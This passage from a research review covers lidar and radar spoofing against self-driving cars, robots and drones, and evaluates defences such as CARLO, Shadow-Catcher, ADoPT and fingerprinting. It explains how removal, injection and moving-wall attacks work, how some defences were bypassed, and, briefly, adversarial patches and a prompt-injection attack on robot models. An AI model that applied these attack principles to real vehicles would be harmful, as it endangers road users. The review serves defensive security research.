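| VLP-32c, unsynchronized | 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 each |
| Helios, unsynchronized | 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 each |
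| XT32, unsynchronized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |

A car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers 18 metres in 1.6 seconds, so even a short attack could cause a crash. When the attack started at 10 metres, the car nearly always stopped in time, probably because it had already braked for the sedan.

The Helios lidar randomizes its timing, which had made removal attacks noticeably less successful against detectors but made little difference in the simulation. In one trial, the detector briefly found the sedan, then lost it again, and the car drove into it.

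The XT32, which uses pulse fingerprinting, gave the opposite result. Removal had deceived one detector in up to 32 percent of cases, but it caused no collision. Sato and colleagues think the likely reason is that the attack removed the object too rarely to mislead the tracker. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. If a detector misses a car in 32 percent of scans, independently each time, the chance of five misses in a row is

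0.32⁵ = 0.3 percent

If a detector misses a car in 96 percent of scans and the scans are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 82 percent. Real scans are not independent, since a detector that misses a car once may well miss it again a tenth of a second later. The calculation therefore exaggerates the protection that repeated scans give, but it explains why an attack that partly succeeds against a detector can fail completely against the vehicle that uses it.

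Ten trials without a crash are weak evidence alone. If one attack in five caused a collision, ten trials would still produce no collisions 11 percent of the time. The 70 crash-free trials with the XT32, across seven start distances, are much stronger evidence, although they cover only one scene and one speed.

### Real cars at 60 kilometres per hour

Before 2025, the fastest car in a physical lidar spoofing test had been moving at about 5 kilometres per hour. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* describes tests on a private road at up to 60 kilometres per hour. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The researchers attacked from the roadside, starting about 110 metres away, and checked whether a neural network detected the pedestrian in the lidar data.

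The researchers tested two lidars with different features that limit the earlier attacks. The Livox Horizon randomizes its timing, so they used the same rapid, unsynchronized pulses as before. The Hesai AT128 uses fingerprinting, so they used a new variant that requires some knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction. In a stationary test, the older method had removed at most about 20 percent of the points in the target area from the AT128 and the XT32. The new variant removed 100 percent from the AT128 and 96 percent from the XT32.

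The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures under attack are for 60 kilometres per hour.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
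| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon result, between 10 and 40 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time without an attack and almost never with one. The paper gives a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres per hour, excluding reaction time. A reaction time of half a second adds another 8 metres, so a system that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would probably brake too late. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

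The attack on the AT128 clearly worked beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, however, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, and within 10 metres it missed the pedestrian more often without one. The paper says the attack succeeded less often at close range because it failed to start in some scans, but the detector was so unreliable at these distances that the test cannot show what the attack added.

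A stationary outdoor test gives better evidence against fingerprinting. Over 15 seconds, the new variant hid a real car 12 metres from an XT32 from Apollo's version of PointPillars 98 percent of the time. The XT32 had prevented every collision in the simulation, but those trials used the older attack, so they do not show that fingerprinting would prevent a crash under the new one. The paper reports no driving simulation with the new variant.

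In a test at 60 kilometres per hour, the researchers also injected a false wall into the data of a VLP-32c, a lidar without either protection. They produced about 1,000 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead, but about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. A false wall may need to last for only a few scans to cause hard braking, whereas an attack that removes a real obstacle from the data has to continue until the car can no longer stop in time. The researchers counted the points in this test but did not connect the lidar to software that could brake.

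### When the false data steer the car

The same team ran a closed-loop test, in which a small self-driving development vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar and the Autoware driving software acted on its lidar data. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. During a removal attack, it drove into the dummy at 5 kilometres per hour. In an injection test at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

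In these tests, Autoware detected objects using Euclidean clustering, not a neural network. This hand-written method groups points that lie close together and treats each group as an object. The crash shows that missing lidar points can lead to a collision, but it is not evidence about the particular weaknesses of learned detectors. A neural network would also have had little data on the dummy, since most of the dummy's points were missing.

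Yahia and colleagues came closer to testing a network in the loop. Their car also ran Autoware, but with a neural detector, and it stopped for its own reflection in a mirror while driving slowly. They used the CARLA simulator to test other mirror arrangements safely.

Neither removal test combined a neural detector with automatic control. A human drove the car that travelled at 60 kilometres per hour, which had a neural detector, and the slow car that crashed under automatic control did not have one. Both tests relied on one lidar without a camera or radar to check it, and the fast one took place on a straight, flat road. The team did not test a commercial robotaxi, and acknowledged that vehicles such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that develop highly automated cars.

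### Robots that lose their position

A robot can also fail without missing any obstacle, because it uses lidar to work out where it is. This is localization, and the usual method is scan matching. The software takes the points p₁, p₂ and so on from a new scan and looks for the movement T, a shift and a rotation, that fits them best to an earlier scan or a map. In its basic form, it minimizes

sum over all points of (distance from T(pᵢ) to the nearest matching surface)²

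If the walls in the new scan are half a metre closer than before, the best fit is that the robot has moved half a metre towards them. False points can make a different movement fit better.

How easily this happens depends on the surroundings. In a street with buildings on all sides, true points from other directions correct the error. In an open area with one building, nearly all the useful points may lie within the part of the scan an attacker can reach. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each point contributes to the fit and used this to predict where localization would be most vulnerable. In simulation, removal attacks at places chosen this way caused an average position error of 14 metres, compared with 1.1 metres at random places.

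They then attacked a ground robot with a VLP-32c lidar outdoors and compared three localization programs. The table lists the resulting errors in estimated position.

| Program | Removal | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

These errors are very large, since an error of 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway is enough for a car to touch the lane line. But they are errors in the software's estimate of the robot's position and don't measure how far the robot left its route. The programs used no satellite positioning or motion sensors to check the lidar. Nagata and colleagues also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which gave the programs fewer distant landmarks.

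Injection did more harm than removal in simulation, but removal did more harm outdoors, probably because the team could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. Unsynchronized removal does not need timing as precise as injection does.

*D-SLAMSpoof* extended the attack to places with many landmarks, where a stationary false wall had usually failed. The new attack moves the wall a little between scans. Scan-matching software rejects pairs of points that lie too far apart, but these small shifts pass the check, and the errors add up. Range gate pull-off exploits a similar weakness in military radar by moving a false signal slowly enough for the radar to keep following it.

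In simulations on three recorded routes, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 percent of trials, compared with 22.8 percent for a stationary wall. In a physical test indoors with a VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100 percent for all three programs. The 100 trials for each recording in that test were repeated runs of the software with different random settings, so the rate is weaker evidence than it would be from 100 separate attacks.

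Two of the three programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine lidar with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Nagata and colleagues had suggested this combination as a possible defence. The indoor result shows that adding the sensor is not enough if the software continues to rely on the lidar. The *D-SLAMSpoof* team had more success with a method that explicitly compares the lidar and inertial estimates and switches to the inertial one if they disagree. In simulation, this method detected 97 percent of the spoofing errors, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct.

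The programs in both studies match shapes geometrically rather than with a neural network. The studies are among the clearest evidence that conventional software also fails when its measurements are false, so replacing a learned detector with hand-written rules would not remove the problem.

An error in a car's estimated position can also affect its predictions of how other traffic will move. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a car's estimated position by less than a metre in a recorded scene, the prediction module wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. The detector and tracker worked correctly, but every object's path had shifted along with the car's estimated position.

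### Drones

Evidence about drones mostly involves sensors other than radar and lidar. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks that project light onto the ground below a drone. The light corrupts the motion estimate from the drone's downward-facing camera and makes the drone drift, especially indoors or at low altitude. Other attacks use sound to disturb the inertial sensors that keep a drone stable. According to the survey, some flight controllers correct the drone's attitude 400 times per second, which leaves much less time to notice a bad measurement than a lidar that scans ten times per second.

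Some drones navigate by lidar or radar, and those that use scan matching could suffer the same errors as a ground robot. Neither *SLAMSpoof* nor *D-SLAMSpoof* tested a flying drone. A small error that a wheeled robot could survive by stopping may be more serious in flight, but experiments on ground robots cannot measure that difference.

### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands, without a separate list of objects that a tracker could correct. Research on attacks against these models has concentrated on cameras.

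Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, or inserted small digital changes intended to create false objects. The other sensors, including lidar, continued to work correctly. They measured the result with CARLA's driving score:

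driving score = percentage of route completed × penalties for violations

Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and each red light the car runs multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 42 out of 100. In the worst case, the attacks lowered the score by 99 percent. Even attacks that affected only some of the images could cause severe failures.

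Correct lidar data did not compensate for camera failure in these models. Sahu and colleagues did not test correct camera data with false lidar data, which could produce a different result. They also used only one route, 1,130 metres long.

Radar has received even less attention in this setting. *Radar2Plan* (2026), a benchmark, tests radar as an input to end-to-end planning, but only in open loop, meaning the planned path does not steer a vehicle, so an error at one moment cannot change what the radar measures at the next. *Radar2Plan* leaves closed-loop simulation to future work.

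### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and produces a robot's movements. Errors can build up because each movement changes what the robot's sensors record next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of 58 attacks, describes a loop in which a wrong observation causes a wrong action, which leads to another misleading observation.

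Half of those 58 attacks involve raw sensor data, but the tests with physical results have mostly used visual patterns:

- *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests on a real robot arm with an overhead camera. A printed patch lowered the arm's success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another, with 50 trials for each condition.
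- Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a sphere with a specially designed surface pattern in the robot's view. It reduced the average success rate of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31 to 40 percent.
- *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), from November, describes patches intended to work across several models and tasks.

These results show that perception errors can ruin a robot's actions even when it has no separate planner. They provide little evidence about lidar or radar, because a false lidar return cannot affect a model that receives only camera images. Researchers have also studied signals sent directly at the sensors. The main example is a set of attacks called Phantom Menace, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) illustrates it with light patterns aimed at cameras.

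There appears to be no published test of lidar or radar spoofing against either an end-to-end driving model or a vision-language-action model. The closest work involving lidar is RIPA, which the survey of 58 attacks describes as a form of prompt injection. The attacker slips instructions into the data a model reads, in this case through text recognition, speech, and lidar or robot-state data. This is a different problem from making a lidar measure a false distance.

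### Malicious use outside research

The experiments on cars and robots took place in simulators, in laboratories and on test roads. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues covers academic papers rather than police or accident reports, so it cannot show whether anyone has used such an attack on the public. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* suggests that an attacker might want to damage a driverless service's reputation in a way that throwing rocks at its cars would not, but it acknowledges that the equipment is expensive.

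A successful removal attack might be hard to recognise afterwards, because it looks like an ordinary missed detection in the car's list of detected objects. The scattered false points that would reveal it appear only in the lidar point cloud, so investigators would need the car to have stored that data.

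## Which defences address the signal, and which the interpretation?

The scattered points that would help investigators after an attack can also warn the car during it. How a defence can use them depends on whether it checks the origin of the signal, the physics of the scene, the network's interpretation of the data, or the agreement between sensors. None of the defences below stops all three of the possible problems, which are convincing fakes, unconvincing fakes and misreadings of genuine data.

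### Is the signal the sensor's own?

A check on the signal can stop even a convincing fake, because it doesn't depend on the shape the false points form. It offers no protection against an adversarial object, whose reflections are genuine.

Commercial lidars already contain two such checks, timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues rated their value and cost after testing nine lidars:

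| | Timing randomization | Pulse fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against injection | high | medium |
| Protection against removal | high | high |
| Risk to eye safety | none | high |
| Added delay | low | medium |
| Loss of range | none | high |

They recommend timing randomization for all future lidars because it costs so little. But their ratings of how well defences stop removal attacks now look too generous. In their own driving simulation, removal caused about as many crashes with the randomized Helios lidar as with unprotected ones. The rating for fingerprinting predates the adapted attack in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which removed nearly all the targeted points from two fingerprinted lidars. Randomization still makes it very hard for an attacker to create a chosen shape in the lidar data.

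One removal attack moves points so close to the lidar that the lidar discards them. It fails against the Hesai XT32, which measures down to zero distance and so has no such blind zone.

Challenge-response authentication tests the signal more directly. The best-known scheme, PyCRA, dates from 2015, and Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, extended it to recovery after an attack. It works like this:

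1. At random moments, the sensor stops transmitting for a short time.
2. The receiver keeps listening. Since the sensor has sent nothing, there should be no echo.
3. If a strong signal still arrives, it must come from somebody else, and the sensor raises an alarm.

An attacker cannot know in advance when the silence will start, and needs time to react to it. PyCRA's designers applied it to magnetic and RFID sensors. Within a year, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, had bypassed it on a medical drop counter with cheap electronics. A digital receiver samples the signal at intervals, so it catches the attacker only if

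attacker's reaction time > time from the start of the silence to the next sample

An attacker who stops transmitting before the next sample leaves no trace.

A lidar that samples every 10 nanoseconds would leave an attacker much less time than a drop counter does. Random silences should therefore expose both rapid, unsynchronized pulses and pulses that follow a predicted schedule. They should not expose a relay, because it transmits only after receiving a pulse and so stops when the lidar stops. The lidar also takes no measurements while it is silent, and a moving car cannot go long without them.

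Sun and colleagues adapted the idea to car radar. Their radar randomly varies the parameters of its waveform and checks whether the response matches. Suppose the frequency of its current sweep rises at 31 megahertz per microsecond, while an attacker replays an earlier sweep that rises at 30. Over 40 microseconds, the frequency difference between the two changes by 40 megahertz, which corresponds to nearly 200 metres of apparent distance. The replayed signal therefore spreads out as noise instead of forming a sharp false object.

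A device that shifts the frequency of the radar's current sweep and sends it back, like the one Vennam and colleagues built, doesn't have to predict the slope, but the slope still determines where the false object appears. A 4 megahertz shift moves the object by 20 metres at a slope of 30 megahertz per microsecond and by 15 metres at a slope of 40. If the radar switches between these slopes from one measurement to the next, the false object jumps by 5 metres unless the device adjusts in time. A device that only delays the signal avoids this problem. Broad interference also remains effective. Hunt and colleagues used it to hide a car from a radar with random start times.

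Sun and colleagues added a second check, radio-frequency fingerprinting, which detects small differences between the received signal and a legitimate one. Unlike pulse fingerprinting, it relies on unintended characteristics of the signal. In principle it could recognise a device that retransmits the current sweep, because the device's electronics alter the signal in their own way. Sun and colleagues built both schemes and describe them as reliable against their own attacks. Neither should detect the faceted reflectors that hid a car from a radar network, since those reflectors transmit nothing.

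### Do the data obey physics?

Software that checks a finished point cloud works with data the attacker has already influenced. Hu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* for checking the signal instead, because a spoofer can evade such software by making the false points fit their surroundings. Several defences rely on the difficulty of doing this with only a few points.

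CARLO, from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, looks for laser beams that pass through a supposedly solid car. It uses two tests:

- *Laser penetration* compares the number of points behind the detected box with the number in the whole wedge of space that contains the box. In the earlier example, a false car had 80 points instead of 2,000, and about 1,920 beams passed through it. Ignoring the ground, the ratio is 1,920 / 2,000, or 96 percent. For a real car it should be low.
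- *Free space* divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and traces every beam. A cube counts as free if a beam crossed it before hitting something. A false car consists mostly of free cubes, while a real car blocks the beams at its surface.

The free-space test completely separated real cars from false ones in the researchers' data, but took about 100 milliseconds per car. The penetration test took 5 milliseconds, but ground points and inaccurate boxes made its results less clear. CARLO therefore uses the penetration test for the clear cases and the free-space test only for the rest, which brings the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

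On KITTI, CARLO caught about 95 percent of the false cars, and at least 99.5 percent of the objects it rejected were false. The few real cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away. CARLO also raised PointPillars' average precision slightly, from 76.9 to 78.6 percent on moderately difficult cars, because it removed ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a vehicle.

The researchers also tried to defeat CARLO with an attack designed for it. They searched for patterns of false points that would make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less free space. The search failed, but it could only transform the pattern as a whole, so an attack that moves points individually might do better.

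CARLO has since done much worse in other teams' tests. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) reports that CARLO's penetration ratios for real and false pedestrians overlapped, because a pedestrian's box is small and a few stray points change the ratio a lot. The free-space test could not tell real pedestrians from false ones either.

### Missing shadows

A solid object also blocks the beams that would have reached the ground behind it, leaving a gap, or shadow, in the point cloud. *Shadow-Catcher* reports such shadows behind 597 of 607 labelled objects in KITTI. Its defence checks for a shadow in three steps.

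First, it draws lines from the lidar past the edges of the detected box to mark out where the shadow should be. The shadow's length is

length = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far end of the object, h its height and H the height of the lidar. If the lidar is 2 metres above the ground and a car 1.5 metres tall ends 8 metres away, the shadow should be 24 metres long.

Next, it scores the points inside this area and within 20 centimetres of the ground. Points near the centre line or close behind the object count most, because stray reflections tend to fall near the edges. A high score means beams reached ground the object should have hidden.

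The last step guards against an attack that the defence itself makes possible, in which someone injects false points into a real car's shadow so that the software dismisses the car as a fake. A small classifier examines how many clusters the points form and how dense they are, because the area behind a false object usually contains points from whole patches of ground, while the shadow of a real object under this attack contains only a few injected points.

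The defence recognised 94 percent of false cars, pedestrians and cyclists placed 5 to 8 metres ahead, and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of real objects. It took between 3 and 21 milliseconds per object on average. The team calculated that an attacker who knew exactly how the classifier worked would need at least 200 points, the most anyone had injected as of 2020, to make it dismiss a typical real object.

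The team expected the method to work only within about 10 metres. At 5 to 10 metres, a patch of ground 2 metres square returns 859 points on average, more than the 200 an attacker could move at the time. At 15 to 20 metres it returns 196, so the attacker could clear the patch and create a realistic shadow.

In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) reverse the method. They search the point cloud for gaps, or shadows, and look for the obstacle that caused each one, whether or not the detector reported it. This could help when the sensor data are accurate but the detector misinterprets them, because a car with a couch on its roof still casts a shadow. It may work less well against rapid laser pulses, which scatter points at random and may fill the gap. The reflective sheets used in the Shadow Hack attack create gaps without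 an obstacle, so they might cause false alarms.

### Consistency over time

A real car does not appear from nowhere in the middle of an empty road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects should move and compares the prediction with the detector's boxes. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, work with the points themselves, so a bad box cannot mislead the check:

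1. ADoPT takes the last ten scans, about one second of data, and estimates how each point is moving.
2. It shifts the old points to where they should be now and merges them with the new scan.
3. It groups neighbouring points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point, since something was already there.
4. If enough new points remain, it reports an attack.

False points can distort the first step by pulling the estimated motion of real points towards them. ADoPT therefore looks for the motion that minimizes

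mismatch between shifted and new points + 2 × differences in motion within a cluster

The second term makes the points on one object move together.

Cho and colleagues compared the three methods on nuScenes. Dense attacks used up to 200 points and sparse ones up to 64. The table gives the percentage of scans that each method flagged. The 3D-TC2 results are for the version that uses PointPillars.

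| | CARLO | 3D-TC2 | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dense attacks:** false car | 48.0 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| False cyclist | 49.4 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| False pedestrian | 48.0 | 56.9 | 95.2 |
| No attack (false alarms) | 47.2 | 20.7 | 4.5 |
| **Sparse attacks:** false car | 54.4 | 53.5 | 85.4 |
| No attack (false alarms) | 47.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 |

CARLO did hardly better than a coin toss here. Part of the reason may be the lidar, which had 32 lasers instead of KITTI's 64 and so gave CARLO fewer beams to trace. The unit of counting matters too. If a defence wrongly flags 3 percent of real objects, and a scan contains 20 of them, it will raise a false alarm in

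1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46 percent

of scans.

Even at ADoPT's rate of 4.5 percent, a car making ten scans per second would get a false alarm about every two seconds, and it could not brake hard at each one. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but this would add to a delay that was already 2.1 seconds, in which a car at 60 kilometres per hour covers 35 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87 percent of the accuracy.

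The detection rates may also be optimistic. Cho and colleagues chose one pair of cluster settings for dense attacks and another for sparse attacks, based on how well each pair detected that type of attack, but a car on the road would not know which type to expect.

More seriously, Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT only against false objects that appear in a single scan. An attacker could introduce a false car far away, or next to a real one, and move it gradually. Once its points enter the stored history, later scans look consistent. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points as soon as ADoPT finds them, but this works only if it catches the object at the start. Range gate pull-off and the moving walls that misled robots exploit the same weakness. ADoPT also misses false objects attached to real ones. Cho and colleagues consider this harmless because the real object is still there,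 but a false extension could make that object seem closer than it is.

### Signs of removal

These defences look mainly for false objects. Attacks that remove real objects with rapid, unsynchronized pulses instead leave a random scatter of points. Sato and colleagues suggest detecting this pattern, which they compare to salt-and-pepper noise in a photograph and consider rare in normal driving. Five of those six researchers later contributed to *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), which presents both attacks at high speed and long distance and a method for detecting them.

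An alarm of this kind can only indicate that part of the car's view is unreliable, so that the car slows down or uses another sensor. It does not restore the missing pedestrian to that view. An attacker who wants to stop traffic might still succeed, because the alarm can make the car slow down.

### What accurate injection changed

CARLO and *Shadow-Catcher* assume that an attacker cannot inject enough well-placed points to imitate a solid object. Sato and colleagues showed that an attacker can now do this to the VLP-16. A complete false car has points on nearly every beam that a real car would block. A lidar that records one return per pulse cannot report both a false point and the ground behind it, so the false points replace the ground points and create a shadow.

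These defences can therefore stop unconvincing fakes, but probably not convincing ones. Their designers foresaw this limit. *Shadow-Catcher* concludes that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the lidar's point density.

The assumption may still hold for newer lidars, because the VLP-16 was the only model on which Sato and colleagues could draw a shape freely. They also inferred the failure from the number and accuracy of their spoofed points, without running CARLO or *Shadow-Catcher* on those points. Checks for consistency over time may hold up better than the others, because the whole false car still shifted from scan to scan.

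### Does the network interpret the data well?

Developers can also change the detector so that it uses the evidence it normally ignores, rather than checking its output. SVF, the other defence in the CARLO paper, first arranges the points as they appear from the lidar's viewpoint, in a grid based on the horizontal and vertical angles of their beams, like pixels in a photograph. In this front view, a partly hidden car appears next to whatever hides it, and a sparse false car has gaps where the background is visible.

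SVF first uses one network to estimate, from the front view, the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. It then attaches these probabilities to the points and passes both to an ordinary detector. The order matters because, in tests of two designs that instead merged the front view with other views inside one network, sparse false cars fooled the system as often as before. Those networks relied mainly on the other views.

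With SVF, even the strongest attack succeeded less than 4.5 percent of the time. Accuracy on real cars fell somewhat, with PointPillars' average precision dropping from 76.9 to 74.1 percent on moderately difficult ones. The researchers then designed an attack against the first network. The average score of its false cars stayed below 0.2, while real cars averaged 0.73. As with CARLO, the attack could change its pattern only as a whole. SVF also relies on the gaps in a sparse fake, so Sato and colleagues' objection applies to it.

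Adversarial training adds examples of the attack to the training data. It helped considerably against objects on car roofs and, in simulation, against reflectors that hide a car from radar, but it did little against sparse false cars.

The standard theory of adversarial training also fits lidar poorly. It assumes that an attacker slightly changes every part of the input, whereas a spoofer can move a limited number of points by many metres. Neither of two defences borrowed from image recognition, feature squeezing and ME-Net, protected Apollo 5.0 from sparse false cars without harming its normal performance. Zhou and colleagues add that adversarial training is resource-intensive and can fail against attacks that were not in the training data.

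Choosing different training data mostly exchanges false cars for missed ones, as the comparison of five versions of PointPillars showed.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a network's answer will stay the same for every change within a stated limit, such as any change to at most k points. This would cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it would also cover changes caused by real objects. If a detector reports an empty road, with a guarantee that changing any 100 points will not alter that answer, it must miss a real car that appears and changes only 80 points. A higher limit protects against more false points but also makes the detector miss more real objects. No guarantee of this kind can separate a convincing fake from a real car, because the two produce the same data.

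### Do the sensors agree?

Comparing sensors can expose even a convincing fake, as long as the attacker has deceived only one of them. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability as the car drives and adjusting its influence accordingly.

In the earlier weighted average, the radar had a weight of 0.1, so a camera error of 20 metres put the combined distance wrong by 18 metres. If the system recognised that the camera was unreliable and raised the radar's weight to 0.9, the error would fall to 2 metres. But this reweighting would also help an attacker who could make a false radar signal look reliable, so the estimate of reliability can't depend only on how strong or clear a signal is. Zhou and colleagues suggest such reweighting for future designs, along with checks for contradictions between sensors and a safe fallback when one fails.

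A contradiction is visible only if both sensors measure the same thing. A single camera does not measure distance, which is why Hallyburton and colleagues could place false lidar points in line with a real car. Miroslav Pajic, a co-author of that work, proposes stereo cameras as a remedy in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles*. Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different places in their images, and the difference gives its distance:

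distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / difference in position

If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and are half a metre apart, the position of a car 25 metres away differs by 20 pixels between their images. At 32 metres, where the false points might be, the difference would be 15.6 pixels. The gap between these values, more than 4 pixels, should be measurable in a clear image, though it shrinks quickly with distance.

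Hallyburton cautions in the same article that nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding when the lidar and the stereo cameras disagree, or what the car should do if they do. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Poster*, found that sensor fusion had not been thoroughly tested against lidar spoofing in practical driving systems, and began building such a test with Autoware and a simulator. Cross-checking also doesn't help when one object deceives every sensor, as the specially shaped traffic cone did with camera and lidar, because the sensors then agree on the wrong answer.

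### Attackers who know the defence

The most demanding test of a defence is an attack designed to defeat it. The table shows which defences have faced one.

| Defence | What it can stop | Attack designed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing randomization | most injection of chosen shapes | unsynchronized removal still worked |
| Pulse fingerprinting | older removal attacks, some injection | an adapted removal attack worked |
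| PyCRA | signals that continue during a silence | bypassed on a drop counter |
| CARLO | unconvincing fakes | failed, in the designers' own test |
| *Shadow-Catcher* | unconvincing fakes within about 10 metres | failed below 200 points, in the designers' own analysis |
| ADoPT | objects that appear suddenly | none reported |
| SVF | unconvincing fakes | failed, in the designers' own test |
| Retraining against roof objects | many misread truths | a new object hid 14 percent of cars |
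| Camera-lidar fusion | false signals to one sensor | false points in line with a real car worked |

CARLO, *Shadow-Catcher* and SVF withstood attacks by their own designers, while outside teams bypassed fingerprinting, PyCRA and fusion. The designers had less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a successful attack after the first one failed, and the attacks they tried were limited to what spoofing equipment could do in 2020.

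Timing randomization and fingerprinting are also the only defences in the table, apart from fusion, that are clearly in commercial products. The 2020 CARLO paper found no open-source driving platform that checked whether its detections were physically possible. Commercial developers may run such checks without publishing them.

UN Regulation No. 155, which applies to new cars in the European Union, requires manufacturers to assess cyber risks and test their countermeasures before a vehicle type can go on sale. Its examples of threats include spoofed satellite-positioning messages and a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor. But it leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer and sets no pass mark for lidar or radar spoofing. The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 similarly describes how to manage cyber risks while a vehicle is being developed, but does not specify an attack that the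 vehicle's sensors must withstand.
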